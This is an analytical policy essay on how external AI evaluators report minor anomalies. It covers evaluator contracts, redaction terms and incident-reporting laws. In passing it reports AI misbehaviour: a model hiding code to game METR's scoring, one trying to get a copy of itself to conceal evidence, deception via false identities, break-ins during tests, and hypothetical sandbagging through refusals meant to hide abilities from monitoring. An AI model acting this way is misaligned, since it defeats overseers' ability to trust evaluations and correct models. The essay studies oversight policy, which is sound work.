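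One excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. It also exempts non-commercial research results from the public version of a model, and disclosures that a law or court requires. A tester making a legally required disclosure must try to limit it and must let OpenAI take part in the proceeding.

OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts, and it has cleared reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular. Under its terms, evaluators effectively need OpenAI's permission to disclose a minor anomaly in an unreleased model. Few would ask for permission to disclose a folder listing. They also seem to need permission to warn the owner of a hacked website, unless a law requires the warning or another exception applies.

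### METR's report on four companies

METR negotiated a different arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use AI agents internally. METR wanted to know whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It wrote a private report for each company, and each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote one public report covering all four.

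The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments. METR therefore decided what the report concluded, but the companies could keep much of the evidence from being published. For example, if METR had found the folder listing in a company's internal records, it could have included the listing in the private report, but the company could have kept it out of the public one.

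METR acknowledges the weaknesses of this arrangement. It mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting details that supported its key claims were redacted without a note. It also left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment.

That description fits most minor, unexplained anomalies. An auditor can't solidly defend a claim about an event whose cause it doesn't know, and an event with no consequences rarely seems relevant. METR's standard is reasonable for editing a single report, but if every evaluator followed it, the public record would contain almost no minor anomalies, and nobody could later search it for a pattern.

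Companies could also leave the exercise silently at any point before they approved the use of their information, so a reader who sees four participants can't tell whether a fifth joined and withdrew.

### A 61-page report and a public summary

METR and Redwood had less freedom in a pilot at OpenAI that summer. Each sent one researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring its own agents. The pilot, which was separate from their investigation of the Hugging Face attack, ran from July 21 to August 11. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers worked on company devices that never left the premises.

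OpenAI received a 61-page report, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The public received a broad summary in October, and OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from it. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose the redactions.

OpenAI had good reason to keep most of the 61 pages private, since a detailed account of weaknesses in a monitoring system could help someone get round it. The company says it has since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes. Stopping the evaluators from mentioning redactions at all is harder to justify, because a statement such as "OpenAI removed four passages for security reasons" would give an attacker almost no information. METR and Redwood expect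 greater transparency in future evaluations.

The Hugging Face investigation shows that evaluators can limit what they publish even when no contract requires it. OpenAI redacted non-public information from that report too. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from the company, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their drafting and redaction decisions. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, which is a useful assurance but doesn't rule out the removal of minor anomalies.

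### The agreements of November 16, 2026

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The four agreements OpenAI announced on November 16 give them less than that, and the terms vary.

Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can set its own priorities, but only within the agreed run, access and resources. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader assessment, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out.

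Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It will have access only to the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. It will share what it learns mainly with OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish some of it. Goodfire is therefore well placed to tell the developer about small anomalies, but it looks more like a contractor than a public auditor, and thezvi makes a similar point.

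OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists "responsible disclosure periods" among the programme's protocols. In security research, such a period gives a company time to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. This makes sense for a dangerous weakness, but a minor anomaly may need no fix, so the company should have less reason to ask for a delay.

### What OpenAI can remove from Apollo's reports

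Apollo will publish two reports. One will cover whether training encourages subversion, and the other will cover evaluations, internal use and whether people could detect the reasoning behind subversion. Each will include its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo couldn't assess.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo calls its right to discuss the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers this right an essential part of the agreement.

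These terms are clearly better than those of the summer pilot. However, the ban on removing unfavourable findings may not restrict OpenAI much, because most information about its internal models is confidential whether or not it is flattering. Apollo's right to tell readers how a redaction affected the report is a stronger protection. It works well for serious findings, but if removing a minor anomaly leaves the conclusion unchanged, Apollo has little to explain.

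Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

This rule makes sense because an engineer's remark over lunch may be wrong, out of date or only half remembered. Staff may also speak more freely if they don't expect to find their words in a public report. And an official statement gives readers a claim that the company is accountable for. British financial auditors request a similar written statement from management about uncorrected errors, but they do so routinely, while OpenAI's attestations seem to depend on someone asking about a particular remark.

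OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argues that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that they can request official statements about things they learn informally.

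The terms described so far affect a minor anomaly in different ways.

| Arrangement | What the developer controls | Can the auditor mention redactions? | Position of a minor anomaly from non-public material |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts | Written approval of each publication | Only in a text that OpenAI approves | Barred unless OpenAI agrees |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Which non-public facts METR may disclose | Yes, though METR marked only the most relevant | Permitted if the company clears it |
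| METR and Redwood pilot | Redaction of a broad public summary | Not independently | Permitted only if it fits the summary and OpenAI doesn't redact it |
| Apollo's 2026 agreement | Redaction of confidential information; attestation of staff remarks | Yes, including their effect on the conclusions | Permitted, subject to redaction and the rule on staff remarks |

None of these terms requires the auditor to publish the anomaly.

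### How a remark at lunch can disappear

Suppose Apollo is checking OpenAI's claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. An OpenAI engineer remembers that an agent once opened a folder unrelated to its task. She took it for a quirk and did nothing. Her recollection can be left out at any of six points before it reaches the public.

1. She has to speak to Apollo. If she isn't on the approved list, a casual conversation now involves her employer, and she may decide that a quirk isn't worth the trouble. Apollo won't come across the story on Slack.
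2. The event has to fall within the assessment. Apollo's access covers agreed claims, specific models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. An agent from the month before may be out of scope.
3. Apollo has to confirm the event or ask for an attestation. For the first stage of the work, OpenAI is giving Apollo access to its monitoring systems and the behaviours they flagged, but a monitor may never have flagged a folder listing. OpenAI can also withhold data because sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to its intellectual property.
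4. If Apollo can't confirm the event, OpenAI has to agree to attest to it. It might decline because checking the story would take an engineer half a day. Apollo can report the refusal, but one unconfirmed folder listing hardly limits its conclusions.
5. The evidence has to survive redaction. The folder's name might reveal an unreleased product, and without the name or the contents, readers may not be able to tell why the event was odd.
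6. Apollo has to think the event worth including. It has promised methods, conclusions and limitations, and a trivial event may not seem to belong under any of them.

Such remarks can be lost without anyone concealing anything. If 60% of them got past each point, only about 5% would reach the public. The losses matter most for small events, because each looks dispensable on its own.

Apollo can still tell OpenAI what the engineer said, because the attestation rule restricts only publication. So a duty to report to the developer, with the notice and logging clauses already described, could work unchanged alongside these terms.

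Apollo could also reduce the loss by publishing totals, such as "We asked OpenAI to attest to 12 staff remarks, and it declined three." This would reveal no secrets and help readers judge how much the rule had filtered out. Apollo could probably do this under the existing agreement, since it is already allowed to say when OpenAI declines an attestation.

### What evaluators asked for

Two months before OpenAI announced its agreements, evaluators and other researchers published much stronger demands in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want restrictions on business ties between evaluators and developers. They want evaluators to have full editorial control, protection from retaliation, and the same access as a developer's highly privileged employees. They also want evaluators to have candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff,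 and prompt, unfiltered communication with the company's board.

The signatories accept that companies need to redact some material, but they want the redaction process to be time-limited and restricted to critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. Companies could therefore remove much less than they could under a right to redact anything confidential. A folder name that revealed a secret product might qualify for redaction, but the mere fact that an agent had opened an unrelated folder probably would not.

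Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, signed the letter in a personal capacity. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI nevertheless limits it to approved researchers. Transluce can accept a limited pilot and still want something better, but its acceptance suggests that even a well-regarded evaluator has little bargaining power.

The letter cites the forum's AEF-1 standard as an example of how such conditions can become agreed terms, and lists METR's Frontier Risk Report, a Transluce evaluation and SecureBio's principles as early cases of adoption. METR's report allowed silent exits and left some redactions unmarked, so following AEF-1, at least as METR did, doesn't guarantee that readers will learn about every omission.

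The signatories come close to proposing a duty to inform the public when they say that embedded evaluators should be transparent about their methods and findings. But an evaluator still has to decide what counts as a finding, and could meet this condition in good faith while leaving out the folder because it thought the listing was noise. Access to the board would be more useful here, since an evaluator could show directors a troubling collection of small events before it had a conclusion it was willing to publish.

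Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which Apollo describes as a minimal starting point, proposes that evaluators build each assessment around a developer's safety claims, try to verify or falsify them, and report on them publicly. This partly solves the problem of deciding what is anomalous. If a company claims that its models never attempt subversion, the evaluator can compare events against that claim. But an oddity with no obvious connection to a claim has no natural place in the report. A short section for other observations would let the evaluator report it without pretending to know what it means.

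Evaluators also withhold information for their own reasons. Under Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), every new project starts at the most restrictive level of secrecy, and anyone who wants to share more has to justify it. Apollo also redacts sensitive material from its own publications, weighing the benefit of publishing against the danger that some research could be misused. The benefit of publishing one minor anomaly is hard to demonstrate, so even an evaluator that is legally free to publish it might keep it private.

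### What the developers offered

OpenAI published its own principles in September. According to Reuters' summary, developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, and assessors should control their findings, though developers may protect sensitive information. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

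In private, Anthropic and OpenAI were apparently less generous. Two people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8. Both companies disputed the overall account. Anthropic said it didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

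Reuters also saw a contract under which an evaluator can't publish confidential information in its reports without the developer's consent. That is compatible with OpenAI's denial. A company that can remove confidential information doesn't need to approve every sentence if nearly everything the evaluator saw is confidential. In practice, the main difference between approval and redaction may be that a company with only a right of redaction can't rewrite the evaluator's conclusions.

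OpenAI told Reuters that its standard practice allows evaluators to disclose whether it made major redactions. METR and Redwood said later that month that they couldn't independently disclose this for the summer pilot. OpenAI may have improved its practice since then, as its terms with Apollo suggest. But "major" again leaves room for OpenAI to redact minor anomalies without disclosure.

Anthropic says that, in its current talks, evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. For new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learn how its models operate and build a working relationship with it.

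New evaluators probably make more mistakes, and one that has never watched a particular agent may report an ordinary habit as alarming. A right to comment would let Anthropic point out the error, and the evaluator could then correct it or print Anthropic's objection. A right to approve also lets Anthropic stop the report. The rule therefore gives Anthropic the most control over evaluators who are still likely to find odd behaviour surprising enough to report.

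It isn't clear which treatment will apply to Faculty, the Accenture-owned AI business that Anthropic chose as its first embedded evaluator. When Anthropic announced the choice, the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

### Why a developer might keep an anomaly private

Companies told evaluators that embedded staff might take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters. Even a report of a harmless anomaly can reveal such information. A transcript, for example, may show how a company trains its agents or what it plans to release. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that the information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. An evaluator and a developer can therefore disagree in good faith about whether to redact a passage.

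A list of minor events that a monitor missed may show an attacker where the monitor is weak, although no single entry would. Records of internal use can also contain employees' messages or customers' data, and those people never agreed to take part in an audit. These are strong reasons to withhold the underlying transcripts, but weaker reasons to withhold a count of anomalies or a general description.

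Raw counts can also mislead. Suppose one developer lets an auditor read 10,000 transcripts and the auditor finds 20 anomalies, while a second developer shares only 500 and the auditor finds two. A news story could make the first developer look ten times worse, even though its anomaly rate is half the second's (0.2% versus 0.4%). A company that expects such comparisons has a reason to give auditors less access. METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the four companies in its report, which may have helped to keep them participating.

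Publishing both numbers would avoid the misleading comparison. If a company removes the anomalies, readers cannot calculate a rate.

*Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an opinion article in the Financial Express, proposes letting an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold when publication might cause harm. The company could correct errors and supply more evidence, but the evaluator would keep control of its technical conclusions, and the final record would include the reasons for any redactions and any material disagreement. This would take the decision about what to withhold away from the company, which has the most to lose. Ruling on every entry is too slow and expensive for forty trivial oddities, so a reviewer could instead check the categories of material that the company removed.

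### What readers lose when redactions are unmarked

Selective publication affects every report, including those from which nobody removed anything. Suppose auditors find an unexplained anomaly that a careful reader would want to know about in 50 of 100 audits, and in 30 of those 50 the anomaly is removed before publication without a note. Readers then see 80 reports with no such anomaly, although the auditors found one in 30 (37.5%) of those audits.

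If auditors marked every omission, readers would see 50 clean reports, 20 reports with an anomaly and 30 with a marked omission. Developers would still keep the same information confidential, but readers could trust that a clean report had no anomaly left out. This would help honest developers with clean results, because readers currently can't distinguish them from developers whose reports leave something out.

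An auditor could tell readers how many anomalies it found, explained and withheld in one sentence: "We logged 43 anomalies in 2,000 runs, explained 31, and omitted the details of nine at the developer's request." The developer would have to agree in advance that such totals aren't confidential. Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, they would be part of the tester's work product, and so confidential unless OpenAI approved their release.

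Requiring auditors to publish the total number of minor anomalies seems more defensible than requiring them to publish each one. It would still be a real duty, because auditors couldn't withhold a total they found uninteresting. But the total depends on what each auditor chooses to log, so totals would be hard to compare until auditors agreed on a threshold.

### When other developers need to know

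The public may have little use for an unexplained folder listing, but another developer could search its own records for the same behaviour. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for passing on such information. Outside researchers would submit flaw reports in a standard format, and developers would run broad disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action. The paper also calls for shared infrastructure to distribute each report to the developers and others it may affect, because jailbreaks and other flaws often transfer from one company's system to another's.

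The break-even formula for telling the original developer can be extended to a second one. Let q be the chance that a real fault also affects the second developer. The auditor should tell that developer if

p × q × L > c

With the earlier figures of $5 million for L and $2,000 for c, the break-even p for telling the original developer was 0.04%. If q is 10%, the break-even for telling the second developer is 0.4%. If both companies use the same faulty test environment, q is close to 100% and the break-even is still about 0.04%. This assumes that the second developer is told privately and doesn't already know about the problem. It also leaves out any harm to the first developer from sharing its information.

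A single folder listing with no known cause therefore probably belongs only in the first developer's log. If the auditor later sees the same habit in another company's agent, both p and q go up, and both companies should hear about it. The auditor should tell every user at once about a fault in shared test software, even if it has done no harm, and about an attack that works on models from several developers. In the Irregular case, other clients needed to know that the test machines had internet access, but not what Claude had done with it.

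Longpre and colleagues designed their system largely for independent researchers, who may fear that testing a public model breaks its terms of use. Contracted auditors are instead constrained by non-disclosure agreements, and legal protection for good-faith research would probably not release them from these. Under terms like OpenAI's, an auditor can't tell one company what another company's unreleased model did.

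The contract could instead permit a limited notice to other developers. The auditor would describe the behaviour and how to look for it, but leave out the transcript and the names of the first developer and its model. For example, the auditor could advise others to check whether their agents open unrelated folders when a task has no solution. There are few frontier developers, so recipients might still guess whose model it was. The first developer should therefore have a short period to object to particular details, but it shouldn't be able to block a warning about a fault in somebody else's software.

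Some of the precautions that developers want would make it harder to notice anomalies that appear at more than one company. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would reduce the risk of leaks, but fewer people could see that two companies' agents have developed the same odd habit. METR could examine internal information from four companies during the same month in early 2026. If evaluators have to work for one company at a time, someone else will need to compare their reports, which will need to include the anomalies that each evaluator thought too small to matter.

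## What the statutes require of developers and auditors

Contracts like OpenAI's let an auditor make disclosures that the law requires, so a statute could require an auditor to report otherwise confidential information. Most of the laws passed so far instead require developers to report, and only for events far more serious than an unexplained folder listing. A bill in the US Congress would also require some auditors to report.

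### Four kinds of incident in California

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, lists four kinds:

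- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from one incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
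- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to elicit this behaviour don't count.

The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. But the 24-hour rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, and only the fourth of the four kinds can qualify before harm has happened.

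On the published facts, none of the break-ins during Irregular's tests seems to qualify under SB 53, since nobody has reported an injury or anything near $1 billion of damage. Mythos 5 used false identities in AISI's tests, but it was trying to deceive the people running a software project, not Anthropic. Anthropic's public disclosure in July therefore appears to have gone beyond what the law required.

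### Deception seen during a test

An auditor is much more likely to see deception than any of the other three kinds of incident. The exception for evaluations is sensible because some tests are designed to get a model to hide what it is doing, and a developer that had to notify the state whenever this happened would have a reason to run fewer of them. But the exception also covers the tests that will often produce the clearest evidence of deception. Some of that evidence may still reach the public, because SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, including how far outside evaluators were involved.

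The exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception. Suppose an auditor is measuring how well a model writes attack code, and the model switches off the developer's monitoring and lies about it. The test had a different purpose, so the exception shouldn't apply. A developer might reply that red-teaming is meant to bring out all kinds of bad behaviour. If the auditor had written down its questions in advance, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, the two sides could use that document to settle the argument.

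Deceiving the auditor may not count, because the definition concerns the developer's controls. When GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to METR, it was cheating METR's scoring, not evading OpenAI's monitoring. The exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception wouldn't have applied, because METR wasn't testing for deception. The incident in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence comes closer to meeting the definition. But OpenAI would have to report it only if it demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, which is difficult to conclude from one transcript that nobody can explain.

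SB 53 doesn't require the auditor to report anything. An auditor could presumably use the reporting system that is open to developers and the public, although the state doesn't have to review reports from the public. The form must include a field for why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and an auditor with an unexplained anomaly has no good reason to give. Reporting the anomaly may also breach the auditor's contract, since OpenAI's exception is for disclosures that a law requires, and SB 53 only allows this one.

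### When the deadline starts

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives the signing date as July 6 and describes the Illinois, California and New York laws as very similar in scope and substance. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm thinks the three laws have together created a de facto national standard. If so, the gaps in their shared definition of an incident matter across the country.

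The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final law, uses California's four kinds of incident almost word for word. It differs on timing, giving a developer 72 hours to report from when it learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) confirms that the enacted law uses this trigger.

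New York's RAISE Act also takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers the same 72 hours. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions in the three laws as nearly identical.

The reasonable-belief trigger suits unexplained events better than California's "discovering", because the developer can't wait to report until it has established the cause. But the developer has to report only if it reasonably believes that one of the four kinds of incident has occurred, so it can keep an anomaly to itself until then.

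The reporting deadlines in Illinois and California both depend on what the developer knows. Suppose an auditor sees signs of a qualifying incident on March 1 but mentions them only in its final report on March 20. The developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that the incident occurred by March 25 and confirms it on April 10. The Illinois deadline is March 28. The California deadline is April 25 if "discovering" an incident means confirming it, or April 9 if a reasonable belief is enough.

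Suppose instead that the contract requires the auditor to give notice within 24 hours, so the developer hears on March 2. If the developer's investigation takes as long as before, it has a reasonable belief by March 7 and must tell Illinois by March 10, 18 days sooner. The state laws set no limit on the auditor's delay, so how quickly the government finds out depends on the contract.

This also gives a developer a reason to prefer a contract that doesn't require the auditor to notify it promptly, since it is unlikely to miss a reporting deadline for something it doesn't know about. A court might treat an auditor's knowledge as the developer's own, but the California and Illinois texts contain no such rule.

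### Europe's wider range of harms

The EU AI Act applies its incident rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider, usually the developer, must track and document serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

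- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This covers much smaller harms than the American laws do. A model that ruined one company's records might cause serious harm to property, even if the damage fell far short of $1 billion.

The Act's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets specific deadlines for "without undue delay". A signatory has two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. Each deadline runs from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

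The code also requires signatories to include patterns from their monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. Minor anomalies can therefore reach the AI Office, but only after a serious incident. This is a practical reason to keep the anomaly log, since a developer cannot report near misses it never recorded.

The code normally requires independent outside evaluators as well as internal testing. Exceptions apply when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Evaluators aren't signatories, so they have no duty under the code to report incidents. The code does direct developers to make reporting easier for third parties, who can report to the developer or the authorities.

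Their access may also be poor. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* explains that under the code, "appropriate" access can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The paper matches "best practice" with querying the model and receiving minimal information about it, and an evaluator with only that access will see plenty of behaviour it can't explain.

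### What an Illinois audit report has to contain

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits. From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the duty covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue the preceding year.

The engrossed bill lists what the auditor's report must include:

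- whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the Act on safety frameworks and transparency
- any material deviations, with an explanation and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls
- the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest
- the method used and the kind of information the auditor reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

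The list doesn't include anomalies, test results or transcripts, because the audit examines the company's compliance, not the model's behaviour. Even the section on reporting incidents to the state is outside the audit's formal scope. The auditor would cover that subject indirectly, because each developer must follow its own published framework, which has to describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

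An auditor must therefore include the folder listing only if it is part of a material deviation or is relevant to the assessment of internal controls. Suppose a developer's framework promises that staff will review every case in which an agent opens files unrelated to its task. The auditor finds 40 such cases in the logs and no reviews. The 40 listings are evidence that the developer broke its own rule, and the report probably has to mention them. If the framework contains no such promise, the auditor has no obvious duty to report the same listings, so a developer can reduce what auditors must report by promising less.

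The list is a minimum, so the auditor may include other anomalies. In practice, the developer may limit this by restricting note-taking, copying and the removal of documents, and by imposing confidentiality. An auditor that can't take notes will struggle to keep a log.

Auditing standards could require more without a change in the law, because auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". AI auditing has few of these so far, but if evaluators came to accept that every audit should include an anomaly log, a developer would find it hard to argue that an audit without one met the legal requirement.

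The Act handles redactions better than many private contracts do. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow. However, the state can also obtain only a redacted version on request, so officials can't read the removed text to check whether a redaction was justified.

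The Act bars auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the audit's result. It doesn't stop a developer from hiring a different auditor the following year. Penalties fall on the developer, for violations such as failing to report an incident or to have the audit done. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

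California added two laws on auditors in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 began as a proposal for the state to approve private bodies that would certify AI models. AB 1405 began as a proposal for a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Approval and registration help keep out incompetent or dishonest auditors, but a competent, registered auditor still needs a rule about which anomalies to report.

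The White House accord of September 29, 2026, which President Trump signed with six technology companies, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies promised to involve an outside auditor, but because the accord is voluntary, it can't legally oblige that auditor to report an anomaly to anyone.

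### The auditor's own duties in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill that would set national rules for frontier developers. The version introduced in July would drop the injury requirement from two of California's four kinds of incident, so any unauthorised access to a model's weights or any loss of control of a model would count. As in Illinois, developers would have 72 hours to report an incident once they reasonably believe it has occurred.

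The bill would require large developers to have an annual compliance audit almost identical to the Illinois one. Those that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development would also have to hire a licensed verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation. The verifier would assess whether the company was adequately controlling catastrophic risk, including the risk from models it uses only internally.

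The verifier would have to report at least every six months, sending its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. The developer couldn't remove anything before the government read it. The verifier would also have two urgent duties:

1. It must send a supplemental report within seven days of determining that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid, that its recommended fixes are no longer adequate, or that something the developer told the government is inaccurate or materially misleading.
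2. It must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of determining that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use.

Both deadlines start only when the verifier reaches a conclusion, as in Section 10A's reporting sequence for financial auditors. A verifier that never decides what an anomaly means therefore has no report to send.

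The regular report is a better route for unexplained anomalies. It must describe anything that limited the verifier's ability to assess the developer's framework thoroughly. If a model's evaluation awareness kept a verifier from assessing it properly, as happened to Apollo with Claude Opus 4.6, the verifier would probably have to report this as a limitation, even if each of the model's remarks about being tested was trivial. The lead assessor also has to certify that the report doesn't omit material information, and the bill prohibits verifiers from knowingly making a material omission. Forty folder listings might be material even though a single one is unlikely to be.

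The verifier and the developer would have to keep the report and its supporting materials for at least five years and show them to the government on request. An official who later became suspicious could look for anomalies that the report left out, if records of them counted as supporting materials. The bill lets the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for assessments and add to the contents of reports, so the department could remove this doubt by regulation, for example by requiring an anomaly log.

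The bill also gives verifiers a reason to report too much. A verifier loses its licence if a model it has approved turns out to be inadequately controlled, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and the developer was at fault for not acting. A cautious verifier might therefore list every oddity as a possible weakness. It would also have to propose a remedy for each one, which may deter it from listing them without much thought.

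These duties would probably not have applied to Irregular. A subcontractor of a licensed verifier takes on the verifier's obligations for its part of the work, but Irregular built and ran tests directly for the developers.

None of this is law yet. The House sent the bill to committee on July 23, and it was still pending there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Its sponsors are now rewriting it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in areas that include outside audits and incident reporting. An outline that one sponsor, Lori Trahan, released on November 19 would allow stronger state laws, so a state could add a duty to report anomalies. The full text of the new version isn't public.

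Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law at the start of December. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. This may help the bill, since Trahan is a Democrat.

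### Three cases

Suppose a contracted auditor finds three problems while testing a frontier model. In the first, the model refuses 30% of routine chemistry questions, up from 2% in the previous snapshot, and nobody can explain why. In the second, a test machine sends data to an unknown address, with no known harm. In the third, the auditor confirms that the model has broken into a third party's database. The auditor's contract includes the sample notice and logging clause given earlier.

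| Rule | Unexplained refusals | Unexpected traffic | Confirmed break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative contract | Auditor logs them for the developer | Auditor tells the developer within 24 hours | Auditor tells the developer within 24 hours |
| California, New York and Illinois | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable without injury, catastrophic harm or deception of the developer |
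| EU AI Act and code of practice | Not reportable | Developer reports within five days if it reasonably suspects a serious cybersecurity breach | Developer probably reports within five days, if the breach is serious |
| FRONTIER Act bill, developer | Not reportable | Developer reports within 72 hours if it reasonably believes that weights were taken or control was lost | Developer reports within 72 hours if this counts as loss of control |
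| FRONTIER Act bill, licensed verifier | Verifier reports them if they limit its assessment or overturn an earlier finding | The same | The same, with a 72-hour referral if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk |

The three states would require the developer to report the refusals only if it found, for example, that the model was refusing in order to hide a dangerous ability from the developer's monitoring, and that this materially increased catastrophic risk. Even then, the exception would apply if the evidence came from a test designed to catch such behaviour. The federal bill could require action much earlier. If a verifier had relied on those chemistry questions to conclude that the model was safe, and then determined that the refusals made the result worthless, it would have seven days to say so, even if it didn't know why the model refused.

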